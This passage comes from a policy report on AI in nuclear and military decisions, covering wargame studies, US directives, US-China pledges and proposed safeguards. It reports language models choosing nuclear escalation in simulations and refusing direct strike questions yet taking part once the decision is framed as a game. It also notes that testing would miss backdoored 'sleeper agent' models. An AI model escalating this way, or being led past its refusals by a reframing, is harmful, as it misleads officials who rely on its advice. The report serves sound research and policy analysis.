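| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The summary of research had little effect on the score, while an instruction to think about de-escalation cut it by more than half. Nuclear attacks fell from an average of 0.08 per country per run to zero, or from about six attacks to none across eight countries and ten runs. That drop would be weaker evidence if most of the six attacks came from one or two games. Scores still rose over the 14 days under every version, but by the last day the best versions scored about 40% below the original.

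Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a model's tendency to escalate in these games is not fixed. But if 50 words of instructions can halve escalation, other instructions can presumably increase it, and whoever writes them may not notice. In the benchmark, sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often.

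Advice that leads to less escalation isn't always better. The game did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. An adviser that never recommends force could also mislead a government whose ally is under attack.

### From a role-played leader to a planning tool

A staff officer would normally ask planning software for options, and the software might answer quite differently than when told to play an ambitious premier who must win by turn 15. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several of its nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

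In that game, two states compete for a fictional resource and only one has nuclear weapons. Launching them destroys the other state and wins the game. A model's choice to strike under those rules reveals little about what it would choose in a crisis where the victim could retaliate. The experiment was mainly about the effect of language, so the researchers gave the models the same history in different languages and compared their final moves. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A ministry that tested a model in one language and used it in another could therefore get different advice than it saw in testing.

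Test results may also not carry over when a model is updated or built into a military system. Newer versions have already replaced the models in Payne's study, and a military system adds its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configured system separately. The tests also need varied questions, because repeating one question a thousand times gives a precise measure of how often a model gives each answer but doesn't show whether those answers are sound.

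Neither models nor human players face real consequences in a simulation. Payne suggests that fear, which a language model lacks, may hold people back, and Kennedy and Khrushchev were certainly afraid in 1962. But players know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that wargames bias people towards action. It is therefore fairer to compare models with players than with leaders in real crises, though simulations may exaggerate how aggressive both models and people would be.

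Having a person choose among the options provides some protection, as long as that person can see how unreliable the options are. An officer who asks once and gets a recommendation to threaten nuclear force can't tell that the next run might have suggested talks. The software could run the same query 20 times and show how the answers varied, which would reveal inconsistency but not an error that appears in all 20.

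### How people react to a rival's AI

The human experiments mostly test whether people behave differently when they think the other side is using AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games from 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. Half knew how much AI the rival had, while the others knew that it had AI but not how much or how it was used.

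The rival's moves were fixed in advance so that everyone faced the same crisis. It began with a maritime dispute, followed by a limited missile attack on the ally. In the last round the rival launched large conventional strikes, which also hit the players' early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. Players chose responses from a list and rated the risk of nuclear escalation on a six-point scale.

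The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of nuclear risk or their choices in the first round. But in the last round, players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities chose a significantly stronger conventional response. They argued that it would make up for what they didn't know and might shock the rival into stopping.

CSIS treats the lack of a difference in nuclear risk as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory, but the games were too small to support that. If 60% of people who face an unknown AI saw a high nuclear risk, compared with 30% of everyone else, an experiment with 14 or 15 people in each group would miss that difference more often than not. The players also discussed their choices together, so one persuasive person could have swayed a whole room. Most importantly, both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games tested the effect of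 knowing about it, not the effect of AI itself. CSIS says future games should include a rival without AI.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a game with 580 human players, 20 times as many as CSIS, to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a day-long exercise on AI in nuclear command with more than 60 officials and specialists. The exercise was intended for discussion, not as a controlled comparison.

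*Out of the Loop Again*, by Schwartz and Horowitz, used survey experiments to study automated nuclear threats. According to Payne's summary, they found that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A leader who threatens retaliation might lose their nerve, and the enemy knows it. A machine that launches automatically removes that doubt, but it also makes an accident more dangerous because someone like Stanislav Petrov no longer has the chance to recognise a false alarm. Surveys measure what people say about an imagined threat, and a real government might not be deterred if it doubted that the machine existed.

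The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* describes a workshop held in Washington with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Participants considered an attack on the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-enabled drones and ranked responses by how escalatory they seemed. Participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered a nuclear explosion intended to disable electronics highly escalatory and politically unacceptable over NATO territory.

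The Atlantic Council concludes that the choice of target, the damage and the casualties matter more than whether an attack uses AI. This is plausible because a government that has lost a radar station will probably care more about the loss than about the software that chose the target. But a ranking of responses to one AI-enabled attack can't show how people would have reacted to the same attack without AI. The conclusion also doesn't address how AI affects which targets get hit. The Council itself warns that the speed and opacity of AI increase the potential for misperception and miscalculation.

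### What the simulations say about sensor fusion

Most of this evidence concerns general-purpose language models or people's beliefs about AI, so it provides very little information about how single-purpose fusion software performs. A program that tracks submarines cannot threaten a city or make a concession. Its errors are false detections, lost tracks and double-counted reports, and neither Payne's games nor the benchmark measures how often those occur.

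The deadlines in Payne's games made the last move decisive, so a losing side had nothing to gain by waiting. They did not give the models less time to think. Fusion software that saves ten minutes could shorten a leader's time for judgement, but the games did not test that kind of pressure.

The accidents in Payne's games are more relevant to this problem because they show what can happen when a state does something unintended and its opponent has to guess why. A fusion error could cause such an act, for example if a navy sank a merchant ship that its software had classified as a missile boat. The games don't measure how likely such an error is, because they begin after the mistake. They also test only language models playing against each other.

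The CSIS games are more relevant because a government can be unsure about a rival's tracking software, just as it can about a chatbot. Geist and Lohn argue that such software can cause harm just by seeming capable. This is consistent with the players' stronger conventional response to an unknown AI. If some of the targets were entangled with nuclear forces, players could have increased the nuclear risk without rating it any higher.

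Some of the players' concerns were also specifically about fusion. A few feared that an attack on the rival's communications would leave its software working with old data and giving worse advice. This concern is technically sound because the uncertainty in a track grows when no new reports arrive, as it did with the ship in the strait. Others worried that the rival's warning software would mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack. Players who disagreed expected that software trained on past data would treat such flights as routine, because wars are rare. But if developers trained it on exercises in which half the crises ended in war, it would have learned a far higher base rate of war.

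*Play to prevent*, from the European Leadership Network's wargaming project of the same name, calls for more experiments on how AI influences real people in nuclear crises. To test how software that fuses sensor data affects officers, researchers could give two groups the same crisis. One group would see separate sensor reports and the other a fused picture, with the same false detection in both. Researchers could then compare how many officers in each group noticed the error, how long they took, and what they had recommended by then.

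## Rules and agreements on AI in military and nuclear decisions

Most rules on military AI deal with weapons that attack without further human action, or with the final order to use nuclear weapons. Software that combines sensor data, ranks targets or drafts an intelligence report fits neither category, because it influences a decision that a person formally makes. A government can therefore follow most existing rules while its officers approve whatever the software recommends.

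### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Semi-autonomous weapons, unlike autonomous ones, attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

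The semi-autonomous category comes close to decision support because it includes weapons that find possible targets, point them out to the operator or rank them. But the software has to be part of a weapon system. Patriot's classification software is, whereas Maven, which ranks targets for many kinds of aircraft and launchers, apparently isn't.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend the directive to decision-support systems. Their version would require one named person to be accountable for each engagement, operators to review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting, and the software to go through the legal review that new weapons receive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but the kill chain also includes mapping and weather software, so reviewers could spend much of their time on software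 that raises little concern. A rule covering only software that nominates targets, ranks them or matches them with weapons would be easier to apply.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and no revised directive appears to be public. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should at least tighten the definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

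The memorandum doesn't mention decision-support systems, but some of its orders cover them because they apply to all national-security AI. One gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national-security AI "and associated guidance". That guidance had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The public text of the new memorandum does not restore this ban, though a classified annex or a later policy may.

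### Pentagon guidelines and acts of Congress

In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six tenets of responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring and cover even software that only makes recommendations. The tenets are not binding, and Defense Secretary Hegseth put more weight on speed in the strategy he announced in January 2026. In it, he promises an "AI-first" force, tells officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect software.

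The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, examined how well project teams follow the tenets by surveying ten officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least first steps, but that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate a rate. More worrying, the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February, which leaves each person with about 100 projects.

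In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions when forces execute a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This wording covers how the decision is carried out, but not the warning data or advice on which the president would rely in making it. The act for fiscal 2026 is more relevant to that data and advice, because it created a Pentagon team that will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

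### Pledges by nuclear-armed states

Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, made the best-known pledge on AI and nuclear weapons at a meeting in Peru in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The published American statement was narrower. In it, the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves both countries free to use AI in missile warning, intelligence and planning.

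The pledge was still an achievement, because at talks in Switzerland earlier that year the Chinese delegation had treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap.

The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning systems and other decision support. The pledge would rule out replacing an officer like Stanislav Petrov with software that passed alarms straight to the country's leaders, but it would not guarantee the officer time to question an alarm or a second source to check it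 against.

Messmer suggests extending the Biden-Xi agreement to all nuclear-armed states or, if they can't agree on a joint text, asking each to make its own statement. Governments would give up little by doing this, since no state is known to want a computer to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. For the same reason, it would change little unless the new statements included the word "informing".

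### UN votes, Geneva and the summit in Spain

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It urges nuclear-armed states to declare that people will keep control of such systems and that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. More than 100 states voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. The resolution is broader than the Biden-Xi pledge because it also covers warning and communications, but it is not binding.

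Talks on a binding agreement have focused on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva, and nearly 100 wanted to adopt binding rules quickly. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that arms-producing countries, including the United States, Israel and Russia, objected. Because every member had to agree, the conference could only extend the talks by two years. Any resulting rules may be optional. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons could leave out a system like Maven, because a person approves each strike.

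The summits on responsible military AI have taken a broader view that includes decision support, but their declarations are voluntary. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of 85 governments endorsed the final text. The United States and China did not. American opposition to international rules is partly a matter of principle. Trump has declared that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.)

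### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ only slightly. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two governments' accounts differed on a more important point.

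| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Result of the November meeting | People must be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should work together to keep AI under human control |

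The disagreement over terminology is mostly harmless. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

The last row, on the agreement between Trump and Xi, matters more. The American account comes from a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, reported by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The second version leaves out small operations, such as boarding a cargo ship. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese report in which Xi spoke of human control in general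 and did not mention military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement included the agreement. Decision-support software would comply with either of Bessent's versions, because a person still gives the order.

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, which may count, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or said that the incident channel is working. Earlier in the month, Bessent had said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

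The governments also have not publicly defined an incident. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who will answer at each end of the channel. Most of the examples experts give involve AI agents breaking into computers. A chatbot's false report about a ship's cargo involves no break-in, so a channel designed for hacking might not cover it.

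### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI to governments might try to restrict its use if the governments won't. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop the limits, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court after Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems.

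Neither of the limits in Anthropic's dispute covered decision support. Maven used Claude during the Iran war, apparently within Anthropic's terms, because people approved the strikes. Even if Anthropic had won the dispute completely, the targeting process in Iran could have been the same. A supplier can also do little to check what its customers do on classified networks.

NSPM-11 makes it harder for other suppliers to set limits. It requires the government to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses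 their products.

The military's strongest argument is that a supplier must not be able to switch off a system during a war. That is a good reason to forbid remote shutdowns, but a weaker one to refuse limits that both sides accept in advance, because commanders can plan around those. The Pentagon could reply that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful operations to carry out.

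The memorandum also forbids suppliers from making material changes to a system without government approval. This could improve safety, since test results for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

The dispute suggests that contract terms can restrict a customer only while it has no good substitute. The Pentagon turned to other companies, and NSPM-11 orders agencies to buy models from several suppliers, which weakens each supplier's bargaining position. A limit set by Congress in law would apply to all suppliers.

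### Safeguards within an armed force

Testing and reporting standards for decision-support systems would address software that fails in unfamiliar conditions or gives misleading confidence levels. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose stress tests in simulated "military ranges" that include time pressure and a risk of escalation. They also want suppliers to declare what they can't explain about their models.

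A convincing test takes many cases. If a tool makes no errors in 100 independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, because a tool with that rate would pass about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Independent testers would have to keep the cases secret from suppliers, who could otherwise tune their products to pass. Testing would also miss a "sleeper agent", a model tampered with to behave normally until a particular trigger appears.

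Commanders object that long tests delay useful tools. This is partly right, but the Pentagon can start by testing the tools that propose targets. Commanders also object that published results would show an enemy where the software is weak. Classified reports to Congress would avoid that problem.

**Verification of AI-derived intelligence.** A rule that every claim must link to its original source could have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship, and would help catch double counting. Auditors could check compliance by following the links in a sample of reports. The rule would slow analysts down. Many readers also lack clearance for the most secret sources, so someone with access would have to check those for them.

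Software could do some of the checking in missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is really a missile. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. These single-purpose tools might have caught the faulty chip in 1980. But software that removes false tracks may also remove a real one. If it shares training data with the warning system, it also shouldn't count as the second sensor under the two-sensor rule.

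**Minimum decision times.** Requiring a minimum review time for each recommendation would help counter automation bias and hurried approval. If each target needed ten minutes, reviewing the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran would take about 167 hours of work, or seven people reviewing at any one time. An air force could easily staff this, so the objection that review would cripple a campaign is weak for fixed targets that planners have known about for months.

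The objection is much stronger for moving targets. A mobile launcher could drive 5 km during the review, and a crew under missile attack may have only a minute to respond. Any workable rule would need exceptions for both cases, and commanders might be tempted to use them too often.

The software's records would show how long each review took, but not whether the reviewer was paying attention. A better check would be to insert a few known errors into the list, such as a building that is now a clinic, and count how many the reviewers catch before it goes any further.

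A president deciding whether to launch on warning has only until the incoming missiles land, and no rule can extend that time. A government could remove the deadline by giving up plans to launch on warning. Military planners object that an attack might then destroy the silos and command posts before the country could retaliate. States with secure submarines can accept that risk more easily because the submarines could still strike back.

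**Targets kept off automated lists.** A ban like the one suggested for the radar station in the strait would address entanglement by forbidding software from proposing strikes on warning radars, nuclear command posts and mobile missile bases. A person could still order such a strike, but would have to raise it separately and justify it.

The armed forces could check their own compliance by searching the software's output for listed sites, though it would again be hard to know which sites to list. Planners would also object that an enemy who learned of the rule could put ordinary air defences next to a protected radar.

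India and Pakistan offer a partial precedent. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. The agreement mainly covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material. A state that listed its command posts or missile bases in the same way would be showing its rival where to aim, so it would probably disclose only the sites its rival already knew about.

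### Safeguards between rivals

A rival has no good way to check whether a country follows the rules on testing, verification or review time. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from a permitted missile that looked identical from the outside. AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to work out how models reach their answers, but their methods don't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. Even if they did, a country could show inspectors one version of the software and use another.

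The agreements most likely to last are therefore those whose violations a rival can see, such as a promise not to attack a listed site. Fujimoto and Benz also recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. Bessent says he expects the US-China dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release.

A crisis hotline helps governments clear up misunderstandings after an incident. If AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, for instance, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first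 need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

Regular test calls would show whether someone answers the line, but not whether they would tell the truth. Armed forces worry that a call could reveal what they know and how they know it, or that an enemy could use the call to stall. A government can also refuse to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

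Officials can report an AI error only after they notice it. In the case of the Chinese ship, labeling the report as AI-generated would have given American officials something to tell Beijing and a reason to check the cargo first.
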